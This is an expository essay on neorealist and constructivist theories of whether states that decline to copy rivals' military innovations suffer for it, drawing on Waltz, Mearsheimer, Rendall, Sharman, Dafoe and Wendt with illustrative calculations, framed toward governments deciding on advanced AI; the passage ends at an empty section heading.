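# Do states that fail to copy their rivals get punished? The neorealist argument, its evidence and its predictions for AI

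## What neorealists claim about states that do not copy their rivals

Neorealism, or structural realism, is a theory of international politics that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wanted to explain why arms races, alliances against the strongest state, and war after every peace recur across centuries and among very different kinds of state. He attributed these patterns to the international system as a whole, in which states have no authority above them and some hold far more power than others.

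Waltz concluded that when a state finds a better way to fight or organise itself, its competitors copy it, and those that don't suffer. The standard examples come from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but the claim is relevant to any government considering whether to forgo a powerful technology that its rivals are adopting. The current example is advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their foreseeable successors. Waltz qualified the claim more than people who repeat it usually do, and his qualifications affect how it can be tested.

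### Anarchy, self-help and the shoe store

In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz used "anarchy" to mean the absence of "a central monopoly of legitimate force", rather than disorder, its everyday sense. No authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. A shopkeeper who catches a burglar can call the police, but a government whose neighbour invades can call only on other governments, which will help if it suits them. Each state therefore has to see to its own security, by its own efforts or with whatever help it can find. Realists call this condition self-help.

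Waltz assumed only that states want at least to survive. Even states that are not greedy or aggressive can end up arming against each other, because one state's defensive weapons look like a threat to its neighbour. The neighbour arms in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it explains why a state cannot ignore a rival's new weapon or reformed army. Waltz thought that too little strength may invite an attack and too much may prompt other states to arm and join forces, so sensible leaders seek an appropriate amount of power rather than as much as they can get.

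Waltz took the form of his argument from economics. An economist can explain why prices in a crowded market settle near costs without studying each owner's character. Waltz held that a theory of international politics does not need a theory of foreign policy, just as a market theory does not need a theory of the firm. One of his examples was the shoe store. Suppose one shop on a street finds a cheaper way to get shoes to its customers and takes trade from the others. Their owners can adopt the method, find another that is as good, or carry on as before and eventually close. After some years the surviving shops will resemble one another, though nobody ordered them to and some of the owners may never have understood why the method worked.

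Competition changes the shops on a street in two ways. Some shops close and their methods disappear with them, which is selection by elimination. Other owners see what works across the road and adopt it, which is selection by learning. Waltz combines the two in his most quoted sentence on the subject, writing that if some states do relatively well, "others will emulate them or fall by the wayside". Emulation here means deliberately copying another state's weapons, organization or policies. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because states disappear far less often than shops do.

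Waltz did not credit governments with good judgment, as *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) shows at length. Mearsheimer, himself a realist, quotes Waltz as writing that the theory "requires no assumptions of rationality". In Waltz's picture, leaders often act foolishly, usually because domestic politics gets in the way of strategy. The consequences of their acts keep the pattern going. States that conform to successful practices tend to rise and keep their position, and others suffer, sometimes enormously. Realists often write that "the system" rewards and punishes, which is shorthand for the effects of rival states pursuing their own ends. A state that has fallen behind is less able to stop them.

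Waltz named two processes that make states more alike, competition and socialization. In competition, as in the shoe store example, a state with worse methods loses out, or copies others for fear of losing out. Socialization, as he used the term, leads states to conform to the system's common practices as they interact. He modeled it on small groups, whose members praise those who fit in and mock those who do not until the misfits conform or leave. Waltz treated the two as aspects of a single process because both reduce variety, but they are worth distinguishing because they give states different reasons to copy. A state may copy a rival's artillery because it fears defeat, and send properly dressed ambassadors because other states will not deal with it otherwise.

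### Waltz's own cases

Waltz's first example is the spread of the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who planned mobilization, railway timetables and campaigns in peacetime, at a time when most armies improvised them after a war had begun. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866. In 1870 it went to war with France and within two months captured the French emperor and an army. Waltz wrote that the major continental powers and Japan then quickly imitated the staff system. He generalised that contending states copy the military innovations of the most capable and ingenious country, so that weapons and even strategies come to look much the same everywhere.

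The case is a good example of competition because the copying came straight after two wars that everyone had watched. But it shows learning rather than elimination, since Austria and France both survived their defeats. Their survival is largely why there were still states to do the copying.

Waltz's naval example is Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who persuaded Germany's government around 1900 to build a fleet of battleships. Tirpitz argued that Germany could challenge Britain at sea only with a doctrine and ships like Britain's own. The example matters to Waltz because a decision-maker gave the neorealist argument as his motive for copying. But Britain outbuilt the German fleet, which spent most of the First World War in harbour, while submarines, on which Tirpitz had at first placed little weight, did far more damage to British shipping. This outcome does not refute Waltz, who held that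 failing to copy is dangerous but did not promise that copying would succeed. Still, a government that reads his claim as advice could copy the wrong thing at great expense.

Waltz chose Soviet Russia as a hard case for socialization because it conformed although, for internal reasons, it would have preferred not to. The Bolsheviks came to power in 1917 preaching world revolution and treated diplomatic conventions with contempt. Trotsky, as commissar for foreign affairs, expected to issue some proclamations to the peoples of the world and then close the ministry. By 1922 the new state needed trade and partners. Lenin sent his foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, to an international economic conference at Genoa and advised him to "avoid big words". Chicherin, who looked and behaved like a traditional diplomat, returned with a treaty with Germany, which was also an outcast at the time.

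That is fair evidence that the Soviet government was under pressure to conform and responded quickly, but weaker evidence that it became like other states. It took up embassies and treaties, but until 1943 it also kept the Communist International, which existed to promote revolution in the same countries with which it was exchanging ambassadors. One can read its conduct at Genoa as conformity, or as a revolutionary state learning which conventions it needed.

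### The limits that Waltz set

Britain and the United States did not copy the Prussian staff in the decades after 1870, and neither suffered for it. Waltz answered that they stood outside the immediate arena of competition. This is plausible, since Britain had the Channel and the world's largest navy, and the United States had an ocean on each side and no strong neighbour. But Waltz wrote that their failure to follow the pattern simply *indicated* that they were outside the arena. That inference is risky, because if not copying shows that a state was not exposed, then no exposed state can ever fail to copy. The argument needs a measure of exposure that does not depend on what the state went on to do, such as a land border with a stronger rival or a recent war. Japan shows why, since it was an island power far from the European armies, yet Waltz listed it among the quick imitators. Its leaders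 had reasons to feel exposed, after Western warships had forced unequal treaties on them, but those reasons come from outside the theory.

Waltz made a firmer claim in the same passage. He wrote that how quickly nonconforming states fall into line depends on how involved they are in the system, and he called this a testable statement. Revolutionary or visionary rulers can refuse to change and still hope to survive only if their country faces little competition from other states. Heavily engaged states should therefore copy their rivals earlier than isolated ones, which may never do so.

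Waltz wrote that competitors tend towards sameness, but he did not expect them to become identical. Competing shops on the same street, for example, can sell different shoes. A state may also respond to a rival's innovation with one of its own.

It may also look for friends. Realists call the effort to offset a rival's strength balancing, and Mearsheimer gives the usual division. Internal balancing means building up one's own capabilities, and external balancing means joining with other threatened states in a coalition. Copying a rival's weapons is one form of internal balancing among several. A state with dependable allies might therefore do without an innovation and be safe, with no damage to the theory. (Waltz advised against a further option, bandwagoning, in which a threatened state joins the threatening one and lets it take the larger share of the spoils.)

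Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that where there are more than two great powers, states rely both on their own efforts and on alliances. Relying on allies can draw a state into their wars. In his earlier essay's account, Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war in 1914 because losing it would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. When there are only two great powers, their allies constrain them less but also help them less. In 1956 the United States could oppose Britain and France over their attack on Egypt at Suez without endangering itself, because its safety did not depend on them. The two leading powers have to balance mainly by their own efforts, which ought to make them the states most eager to copy each other.

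*Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato 2015) examines two centuries of great-power behaviour and concludes that great powers have typically avoided balancing through alliances but have consistently armed and imitated their rivals' military advances. If this is right, great powers seldom use the alternative that Waltz allowed, which is to rely on allies, and the pressure on them to copy is stronger than he suggested. The finding covers only great powers. Most states are small, and a small state protected by a strong ally is in a different position.

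Some states that do not copy their rivals would like to but cannot. Taliaferro (2006) argues in *State building for future wars* that a state's ability to extract and mobilise resources from its own society shapes the kind of internal balancing it is likely to pursue, and that this ability depends on its institutions, nationalism and ideology. He uses six rising or declining great powers over three hundred years, including China, Japan and Prussia, only to illustrate that the argument is plausible. A state that lacks the money or organisation to adopt a weapon tells us little about forgoing, which is the decision not to develop or use a technology that one could have. Such a state may fare very differently from one that forgoes the weapon, because it is also weak in other ways, and its troubles may have nothing to do with the missing weapon.

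Waltz admitted that his theory does not specify what states will copy, how fast or how closely, and this is its largest gap. It makes the claim hard to falsify. If a state has not copied its rival after ten years, a defender can answer that it will, that it has copied something else that mattered more, or that it was never part of the competition. Mearsheimer, also a realist, notes a related difficulty. Waltz claimed to explain outcomes and not the behaviour of particular states, so a great power that acts recklessly does not contradict him, and his theory does not specify how much foolish behaviour to expect. To count against Waltz, a case would need a state that was exposed to a rival by some independent measure, could afford the innovation, had no ally who made up for its absence, and did well despite declining the innovation for a long time.

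### Three meanings of punishment

Even then, "do well" needs a definition, because writers on this subject use punishment for at least three different outcomes.

The harshest punishment is state death, the end of a state's control over its own foreign policy, whether through conquest, annexation, merger or dissolution. In the familiar example, Russia, Prussia and Austria, all with much larger armies, divided Poland among themselves in three steps between 1772 and 1795. Selection by elimination requires many such deaths. To show that failing to copy caused them, researchers have to count the states that disappeared, compare them with the survivors, and check whether the states that died had lagged in military practice or had simply been small and badly located.

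Far more often a state survives but loses power or influence relative to others. Austria in 1866 kept its independence but lost its place in German affairs. To test whether failing to copy rivals causes such losses, a study has to track the relative power of both adopters and non-adopters over time and allow for everything else that affects it. For example, the Dutch Republic's armies worked out methods of drill around 1600 that much of Europe copied, yet by the middle of the eighteenth century it was no longer a great power, mainly because its neighbours were so much larger. Great powers also lose rank for other reasons that have little to do with imitation. Mearsheimer lists Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany as states that tried to dominate their regions, against the logic of Waltz's theory. All four suffered heavily for it, although none lagged behind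 its rivals militarily.

In the mildest sense, punishment is pressure that leads a state to copy its rivals late, after a fright or a bad war. Britain and the United States set up general staffs in the first decade of the twentieth century, after wars in South Africa and Cuba had exposed how poorly their armies were run. On this reading, they were under competitive pressure after all, but less of it than the states at the centre of the competition. To detect this kind of pressure, researchers have to look at the order of events and at what ministers and officers wrote at the time. These can show whether a state copied because it feared a rival, because the foreign model was fashionable, or because copying helped one domestic faction against another. Counting states or measuring their power can't show this.

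## Whether competition can select states as it selects firms

Waltz's shoe store comparison needs more support than he gave it, because states rarely disappear. Economists had argued over the same idea for almost thirty years when he published his book, and some of their objections apply more strongly to states than to firms.

### Where the argument came from

By the 1940s critics were challenging economists' textbook model of the firm, in which a firm calculates its most profitable output and produces exactly that amount. They pointed out that a firm with only a few competitors often can't calculate what one more unit will earn, that several people usually make its decisions, and that managers want things besides profit. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces Waltz's argument to this dispute and notes that international relations scholars met the same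 difficulty about two decades later, when it became hard to keep treating a government as a single, calculating decision-maker.

In 1950 the American economist Alchian offered a way round the problem in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He began with an extreme model in which firms act at random, with no foresight. Those that happen to make money survive and the others close, so an economist who looks at the market later will find firms whose methods suit the conditions, even though nobody chose them with foresight. Alchian then added imitation and trial and error. In his account, a firm can survive without being the most profitable, because "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

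The idea has a military background. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), Alchian came to see the importance of uncertainty through his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

Two other economists made similar arguments in the next three years. Stephen Enke compared surviving entrepreneurs to houseflies that find themselves indoors on a cold night, though they are no cleverer than the flies dying outside. Milton Friedman wrote that a firm's decisions might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", and that competition would still leave mostly firms that behaved as if they maximised profit. Waltz cited none of the three in *Theory of International Politics*, but Rendall finds their influence unmistakable. Waltz's competition corresponds to the survival of better-adapted firms in Alchian's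 model, and his socialization to the imitation of successful ones. The economists' influence also explains why Waltz did not need to assume that leaders are sensible, and why he denied that his theory could predict what any one state would do.

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the analogy between natural selection and competition among firms in 1952. Animals produce far more young than their surroundings can feed, so most die, and small differences help to decide which. One of her objections was that nothing in business ensures that "more firms would constantly be created than can survive". Where a market has room for every firm, badly run ones survive too. Rendall thinks the objection applies even more strongly to states, because far more have appeared than have been destroyed, and countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive.

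Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* that Penrose also thought an analogy could explain something only if there was reason to think the two processes had enough in common. She objected that a theory modelled on organisms leaves out business people's desire for profits, which they act on. She also complained that talk of natural laws made the growth of firms seem inevitable and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. Her example was John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to the breeding of a prize rose, for which the gardener sacrifices the other buds. Levallois reports that Penrose was much friendlier to evolutionary economics late in life, but her complaint still applies to governments. If a minister orders battleships because "the system" requires them, that is still a decision other people can dispute.

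### Selection by elimination

A little arithmetic shows how much difference the death rate makes. Suppose that some states copy successful practices and others do not, that none of them ever changes its habits, and that no new states appear. Let d_N be the share of non-emulators that die each year and d_E the share of emulators. The odds, meaning the number of non-emulators for each emulator, then change by the same factor every year, and after t years they are:

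odds(t) = odds(0) × ((1 − d_N)/(1 − d_E))^t

The table works through two cases that begin with 100 emulators and 100 non-emulators. The death rates are invented for illustration.

| | States | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emulators that die each year | 0.2% | 15% |
| Emulators that die each year | 0.05% | 5% |
| Length of time | 100 years | 10 years |
| Non-emulators left, out of 100 | 82 | 20 |
| Emulators left, out of 100 | 95 | 60 |
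| Non-emulators as a share of survivors | about 46% | about 25% |

For the states, the yearly factor is 0.998 divided by 0.9995, or about 0.9985. Over a hundred years, the odds fall from 1 to about 0.86, a share of 46%. For the firms, the factor is about 0.895, and the odds fall to about 0.33 in ten years.

In this example, failing to copy quadruples a state's yearly risk of death and only triples a firm's. Yet the mix of states hardly changes in a century, because the speed of selection depends roughly on the difference between the death rates of those that copy and those that don't. That difference is 0.15 percentage points for the states and ten points for the firms. At these rates, the states that fail to copy would take about 730 years to fall to a quarter of the total. The mix of firms would change as much in about sixteen months as the mix of states does in a century.

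States' death rates have varied from period to period, and selection would be faster in a more violent world. If the death rates of emulators and non-emulators were both ten times as high, non-emulators would fall to about 18% of the surviving states in a century, but 126 of the original 200 states would have disappeared by then.

The formula also leaves out the birth of new states. In biology, survivors breed and their offspring inherit their traits, but a new state need not resemble the successful ones. Suppose that a new state replaces each one that dies, and that only half of the newcomers copy successful practices. With the death rates in the table, non-emulators would then never fall below 20% of states, because newcomers would keep replenishing them. Rendall points out that Alchian and Waltz concentrated on survival and neglected reproduction. He counts the United States, which grew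 out of British colonies, as the only indisputable case of a great power's offspring becoming a great power.

Selection also requires that states that fail to copy their rivals die more often than states that copy them. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who observed that states have died in waves around major wars, and that geography often determined which ones died. Germany overran Belgium and Norway in 1940 but left Switzerland and Sweden alone, and few people would attribute this to better Swiss and Swedish foreign policy. If location explains most deaths, d_N and d_E are nearly equal, and the pattern of deaths is no evidence of whether copying helps states survive.

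A defender of Waltz might answer that the harsh selection took place long ago, and that today's states descend from the survivors. This holds only if the traits that help states survive stay much the same for centuries. That may be true of general caution, but it is hardly true of weapons and military organisation. The answer also doesn't explain what would eliminate a state that later lost those traits.

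States can also change their habits without dying, and even slow copying changes the mix of states far more than elimination does. If death rates for states stay as in the table and one in fifty of the remaining non-emulators starts copying each year, non-emulators make up about 6% of states after a century, compared with 46% with elimination alone. If military practices spread widely among states, learning must account for most of the spread.

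### Selection by learning

The political scientist Jason Sharman lists five requirements for this kind of learning. States need frequent feedback on how well their practices work. Their circumstances must change slowly enough that a lesson still holds when they next apply it. Causes must be clear enough for a government to tell which practice brought success. Governments also need an incentive to improve and the ability to reform their institutions.

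States get feedback from war far less often than firms get it from sales. A shopkeeper can tell from the takings within a month whether a new supplier was a good idea. Mearsheimer counts four wars between European great powers from 1815 to 1914. There were none from 1871 to 1914, so an officer who joined a European army in 1871 could retire without having seen his country's methods tried against an equal.

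Austria's experience shows how copying a successful rival can fail when conditions change quickly and the causes of success are unclear. After losing to France in northern Italy in 1859, the Austrian army trained its infantry to charge with the bayonet as the French had done. In 1866 the charging columns met Prussians with breech-loading rifles, who could reload lying down and fired several times as fast as the Austrians. Austria had promptly copied the most recent winner, but the tactics were out of date within seven years. Observers could attribute the new defeat to the Prussian rifle, the railways, the general staff or the Austrian commander's mistakes, and each explanation called for a different reform.

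Governments that know what to copy may still be unable to do it. The Ottoman sultan Selim III met every condition on Sharman's list except perhaps the last. He set up a new army on European lines, but it threatened the position of the old corps, whose soldiers overthrew him in 1807.

Sharman goes further and argues that learning cannot replace elimination, because the incentive to learn depends on the threat of elimination. Reform is expensive and makes enemies at home, so governments have little reason to go through with it if states that neglect it survive anyway. If he is right, the low death rate of states undermines both of Waltz's mechanisms.

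This seems too strong as a general rule. An incentive requires only that leaders expect to lose something they care about, and defeat can harm them greatly without ending the state. France survived the war of 1870, but it lost Alsace and part of Lorraine and had to pay five billion francs, and Napoleon III lost his throne. Fear can also motivate reform when no state has died recently. If every threatened state reforms in time, none of them dies, even though the danger was real. But then a low death rate is consistent with both strong pressure and no pressure at all.

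Sharman's argument has some force over longer periods. Governments need grounds for fear, and if badly armed states come to no harm for several generations, finance ministers will begin to question military spending. Fear also supplies only one of the five conditions. It makes a government try harder without helping it identify which practice won the last war, so a frightened government may copy the wrong practice faster.

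Coercion could supply an incentive too. After 1945 the United States and its allies occupied Japan and western Germany and pressed both to adopt new constitutions. A state that changes under occupation has not learned that the new practice works better, though. And a victor may prefer the loser not to copy successful practices. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 banned Germany from having tanks, submarines, an air force and the general staff that other countries had spent decades imitating. Coercion therefore spreads effective practices only when the stronger state wants them to spread. (States may also copy to win acceptance from others, which is an incentive that involves no military threat.)

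Competition can thus push states to learn without destroying many of them, as long as leaders expect failure to be damaging. Sharman's other conditions are better reasons to doubt that states will learn quickly or accurately.

### Losing rank instead of dying

Waltz answered his critics in 1986 by pointing to oligopolies, industries with only a few large firms. Such firms seldom go bankrupt, he wrote, but their fortunes "nevertheless rise and fall", and so do those of great powers. He thought an oligopoly was a better model for international politics than a market of many small firms.

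The reply replaces state death with loss of rank, which makes selection much faster. The earlier formula still works if growth rates replace survival rates. Suppose emulators and non-emulators start with equal total power, and that the emulators' power grows by 2% a year and the non-emulators' by 1.5%. After a century the non-emulators hold about 38% of the total, although no state has died. This is a larger shift than state deaths produced in the table. The calculation assumes, but does not show, that failing to copy slows a state's growth.

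Rendall thinks Waltz's reply is good but argues that it changes what competition rewards. Waltz had assumed that states pursue security because those that neglect it suffer. But if the reward is a place among the great powers, cautious states won't necessarily do best. States can survive under many different policies. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived, while stronger states collapsed.

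Rendall therefore redefines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He prefers influence to power because a state may not use the power it has. Between the world wars, for example, the United States had far more power than influence. He specifies "expected" influence to exclude luck, just as a fast gazelle is fitter than a slow one even if a lion happens to catch the fast one.

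Rendall argues that being copied is also a form of influence, and that it can harm the state that goes first. Revolutionary and Napoleonic France conquered half of Europe and showed how much effort a government could draw from a nationalist population. Other countries, above all Germany, learned to do the same, and a united, nationalist Germany then overtook France. French nationalism was a great success as a practice, even though its spread left France worse off.

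Rendall mainly compares Sweden with Prussia. After the 17th century Sweden gave up trying to be a great power and had three centuries of relative peace. Prussia became a great power through war and then the core of a united Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up defeated and partitioned. Sweden is the better example for a state that wants security. But Prussia and Germany did far more to shape European politics, and they are the kind of state that a theory of great powers is about. Security was plainly not the first concern of Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, he complained that if Germany backed down it would be free to make money and "develop into ninnies".

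On this view, reckless states keep appearing among the great powers because states rarely join them without taking risks. Rendall compares great-power politics to a casino. Gambling is a poor way to earn a living, but everyone at the high-stakes table gambles, because people who want a steady income stay away. Risk-taking states can rise this way even if their governments are not seeking influence. They may believe that they are spreading a faith or defending their country, as long as the belief leads them to expand.

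Competition within a state can favor policies that weaken it against other states. In the early nineteenth century, European monarchs were wary of nationalism because it threatened dynastic rule, and they removed people who appealed to it, even though nationalism would have strengthened their armies. Voters in democracies usually put their own safety first and reward politicians who do the same. Democracies therefore avoid some wars that would have increased their influence, and on a strict reading of the theory they should lose influence to less scrupulous states.

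Rendall answers with evidence from worker-controlled firms. Many last for decades, although they put more weight on keeping jobs and less on profit, which should let competitors drive them out. They seem to be rare because few are started, not because they fail more often. They probably make up for pursuing profit less hard by being more productive, since workers who share the profits have more reason to work well and to share what they know. Rendall argues that the Western democracies could likewise safely compete less hard than the Soviet Union because they had a much larger economic base. The example also weakens the original analogy between firms and states, because even in markets, organisations can survive without doing everything they can to win.

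Rendall's argument fits the history of Prussia better than Waltz's does, but it is hard to test. There have rarely been more than eight great powers at a time, so one lucky war or foolish emperor can change the overall pattern. Rendall defines fitness as expected influence to exclude luck, but historians can observe only what happened, which luck helped to determine. He also allows a policy to raise influence in the short run and lower it later, as the extreme nationalism of Germany and Japan did in the 1930s and 1940s. This means almost any outcome can fit his argument. In 2022, for example, he judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised its expected influence in the short term. But Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO less than three months after the invasion, which could equally count as a loss of influence for Russia.

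If Rendall is right, a state that mainly wants to be safe may forgo much of what great powers do and lose only rank, but one that wants to stay at the top has less choice about copying its rivals.

### Assuming that states are rational

Another defense of the claim that states copy one another relies on foresight instead of selection. A rational government would adopt a rival's better weapon because it could foresee what might happen otherwise, and no state would have to be destroyed or lose a war first. According to Mearsheimer, a rational state pays attention to its surroundings, estimates how others will react to its actions, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of the available strategies, and considers long-term effects. It can still make bad mistakes because it has incomplete information and its rivals have reasons to mislead it.

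Mearsheimer argues that Waltz seriously weakened his theory by rejecting this assumption. Great powers produce most of the international outcomes that the theory is meant to explain. If their leaders often act foolishly, there is no good reason to expect a coalition to form in time against an aggressor. None formed against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, and Germany's opponents failed to combine effectively in the 1930s. Hitler came close to defeating the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1941, and might have controlled much of Europe for longer had he never attacked it. The same doubt applies to imitation, since foolish leaders may not recognise the right innovation and adopt it before the next war.

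In Mearsheimer's view, foolish governments also change what sensible ones should do. A state with reckless neighbours cannot rely on deterrence, because they may attack even when it is unwise, or on allies, who may be just as foolish. It should therefore try to become much stronger than Waltz recommended and sometimes consider a preventive war. Rivals will find this threatening and arm further. If he is right, states are under more pressure to match each other's weapons when governments are unreliable than when they all calculate well.

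The assumption of rationality also has problems. Rulers' interests differ from their countries', and many rulers have acted for honour, ideology or private advantage. Rendall gives the example of Melos, a small island that defied Athens during the Peloponnesian War and was destroyed. Waltz can easily explain this, since he expected imprudent states to suffer, but it is hard to explain with a theory in which states carefully seek survival. Rendall also rejects Mearsheimer's view that Hitler's attempt to dominate Europe was a reasonable gamble for security. Even people who think ahead can misjudge causes, and the Austrian generals who adopted bayonet charges after 1859 may have reasoned carefully from the evidence they had.

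The two approaches offer different explanations for why a state forgoes a useful weapon. Waltz would allow that its leaders had blundered and would expect the state to suffer for it. If leaders are rational, their decision suggests that they judged the weapon too costly or had found another way to stay safe. A state that forgoes a weapon for such reasons could do well for a long time, and its success would not show that blunders are harmless.

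### Competition and the long-run path of technology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later turned to AI governance, has made a version of the argument about technology rather than the fate of particular states. He starts from technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and reshapes society. Historians and sociologists mostly use the term as a criticism. Many of them are constructivists, who study how engineers, users and officials shape machines through choices that could have gone differently.

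Dafoe argues that both views can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one ministry over five years will find arguments, accidents and real alternatives, but the choices made there may make little difference to the general direction of change across many societies over several centuries.

Dafoe calls the mechanism behind this "military–economic adaptationism". Competition between societies for wealth and military strength limits the paths along which technology and social institutions develop together. A society can turn down a technology that would make it richer or stronger, but others will probably adopt it. They will then have more resources to expand or to put pressure on the society that refused, or they may simply be copied. He treats this as one case of a more general theory in which various forces select among technologies and the institutions that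 go with them. Where consumers' tastes or professional rules are the main selective forces, outcomes may look much more like those constructivists describe.

The growth example shows why the length of time matters. If emulators grow by 2% a year and non-emulators by 1.5%, the non-emulators' share of power falls from 50% to about 49% in ten years, which is too small a change to notice among the effects of wars, harvests and elections. After two hundred years the share is about 27%, so a historian of the whole period would see a strong trend that no government had felt very clearly at the time.

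The argument requires competition to continue, but it can stop if one power defeats the rest. Mearsheimer mentions that this happened in ancient China under the Qin, and that Rome also achieved hegemony. An agreement that binds all the main rivals could also remove the competitive pressure. The argument also requires the technology to give adopters a steady lead to build on, so its advantage must last and must outweigh whatever else makes societies rise and fall.

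In hindsight, people can easily attribute a technology's spread to its usefulness and overlook rival technologies that might have worked as well. A fair test would have to establish the technology's military or economic advantage independently of its spread.

Even if Dafoe is right about the long run, it is hard to tell from his argument how soon a state will suffer for refusing a technology. In the growth example, a government that refused would reduce its side's share of power by about one percentage point in ten years. Most governments would consider that loss small enough to accept if they had good reasons to refuse.

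## Constructivist and institutionalist explanations of why states grow alike

Almost every country has a defence ministry, a census and a national school system, including countries that face no serious military threat. Competition can't easily explain all of this, since few states can have lost a war because they had no census. Two schools of thought offer other explanations. Constructivists in international relations hold that shared ideas shape what states want and whom they fear, and therefore how hard they compete. Sociological institutionalists, who first studied organisations such as schools and firms, hold that organisations often copy each other to look proper. If either school is right, a government may copy its rivals even when failing to do so would not have harmed it, so the spread of a practice is weak evidence that states without it suffer.

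### Three kinds of anarchy

The best-known constructivist reply to Waltz is Alexander Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). Wendt accepts that states live in anarchy, with no authority above them, but denies that this alone makes them compete. He calls anarchy "an empty vessel", whose effects depend on what states believe about one another. The United States, for example, worries less about five hundred British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones.

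Wendt describes three "cultures" of anarchy, named after the philosophers Hobbes, Locke and Kant. In the Hobbesian culture, states treat each other as enemies. Each believes that the others reject its right to exist and will fight it without limits. Governments therefore plan for the worst case, treat relative military strength as decisive and may strike first. Weak states disappear, the survivors all become similar fighting organisations, and few countries manage to stay neutral. People who say that states must copy their rivals or die usually have this world in mind.

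Lockean states are rivals that may fight over a border or a trade route, but they recognise each other's sovereignty, so the loser of a war normally survives it. Small states can last, and neutrality is respectable. Wendt argues that Waltz was describing this Lockean culture, because Waltz's states seldom die and mostly want security. Waltz's comparison with markets supports this reading. Shopkeepers compete for customers, but they can leave their shops unguarded by day because the law stops competitors from burning them down.

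In the Kantian culture, states are friends who settle disputes without force and defend each other against outsiders. The United States and Canada quarrel over fishing and trade, but the US government does not consider using its army to get its way. Friends differ from allies, who also fight side by side but expect the arrangement to end and know that they may later fight each other.

On this view, the penalty for not copying another state's weapon depends on the relationship between the two states. Between enemies it could be destruction, and between rivals it could be a lost province or a weaker bargaining position, while a friend's superior weapon is an asset. Wendt thinks states lived in a Hobbesian world of enemies for much of history, European states founded a Lockean world of rivals in the seventeenth century, and a Kantian world of friends has been tentatively forming in the West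 since the Second World War.

He also separates how violent a culture is from how deeply states accept it. A government may follow the rules of its culture because others force it to, because it benefits from doing so, or because it thinks the rules are right. Any of these motives can sustain any of the cultures, even the most violent, since governments have sometimes thought war glorious as well as necessary. States with different motives may behave identically until the pressure to conform ends. Those that were forced should then stop following the rules at once, those that followed them for the benefits should stop when the disadvantages outweigh those benefits, and those that think the rules are right should keep following them.

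### Elimination, imitation and learning

Wendt gives some weight to selection by elimination, which he calls natural selection. He cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. He thinks that among early groups with no shared institutions, aggressive ones probably spread at the expense of the rest. But elimination works only where survival is difficult, and Wendt argues that it has not been difficult for most recognised states in recent centuries. He concludes that similarities between modern states come mainly from what he calls cultural selection, through imitation and social learning.

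Counting state deaths led to much the same conclusion about learning, but Wendt adds that states need a standard of success to decide whom to imitate, and that this standard changes. Medieval Europeans often admired a pious life more than a profitable one. Conquest once brought rulers glory but now makes a state an outcast. A government might therefore copy a conqueror in one century and avoid resembling one in the next, even if conquest was equally profitable in both. To predict imitation, a neorealist needs to know who won the last war, while a constructivist also needs to know what people at the time counted as winning. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice because people tend to admire the strong.

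Social learning goes further, because it can change what a state takes itself to be. Wendt imagines two parties who meet without any shared ideas. The first acts on its own idea of the situation, perhaps as a trader or a conqueror. The second interprets the act, may revise its own ideas, and responds. The first then interprets the response in the same way. After many rounds, each has come to see itself partly as the other treats it. The stronger party has more influence over the result, since it can reward behaviour that fits its view and punish behaviour that doesn't. A new government that its neighbours treat as an outlaw may in time take on that role. Wendt illustrates the model with everyday scenes, such as a teacher entering a classroom, and acknowledges doubts about whether theories of learning apply to states.

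### How a belief in ruthless selection can come true

Wendt writes that the beliefs behind power politics "generate actions that confirm those beliefs". Suppose two governments want only to be safe, but both believe that rivals destroy any state that falls behind. Both arm, and in the security dilemma that follows, each takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right. Staff colleges teach the belief to new officers, and the manufacturers and armed services that benefit from the arms race lobby to continue it. By then, a government that stopped arming might be in danger, although neither state threatened the other at the start.

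Realists usually trace the dilemma to uncertainty, which no government can escape. Wendt replies that uncertainty comes in degrees. Norway can't be completely sure of Sweden's intentions, but it would be absurd for the two countries to prepare for a war of survival against each other.

An invented example shows when his argument works. Two states each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. If neither adopts it, each gets a payoff of 4. If both do, each gets 2, because they have paid for weapons that cancel out. A state that adopts alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. Let p be the probability, in one government's estimate, that its rival will adopt. The average payoffs are then:

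- adopting: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p
- abstaining: 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p

Adopting is better whenever p is above one third. Two governments will therefore both adopt if each thinks the other is likely to, and both abstain if each thinks it unlikely. In either case, their expectations turn out to be correct.

If a state that adopts alone can force its rival to give way, and so gets 5 instead of 3, adopting yields 5 − 3p. That is more than the 4 − 4p from not adopting, for every value of p, so both governments will adopt whatever they expect of each other. Expectations can therefore create an arms race between states that mainly want safety, but they aren't needed to explain one between states that want to dominate. Wendt would answer that culture also influences whether a state wants safety or dominance.

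Even in the first version, a government cannot safely drop the belief by itself, because it gets 0 if it abstains while its rival adopts. Wendt emphasises that a whole community holds such expectations and has to change them together. His argument therefore supports negotiating mutual restraint more than it supports forgoing a weapon alone.

### Three routes to sameness

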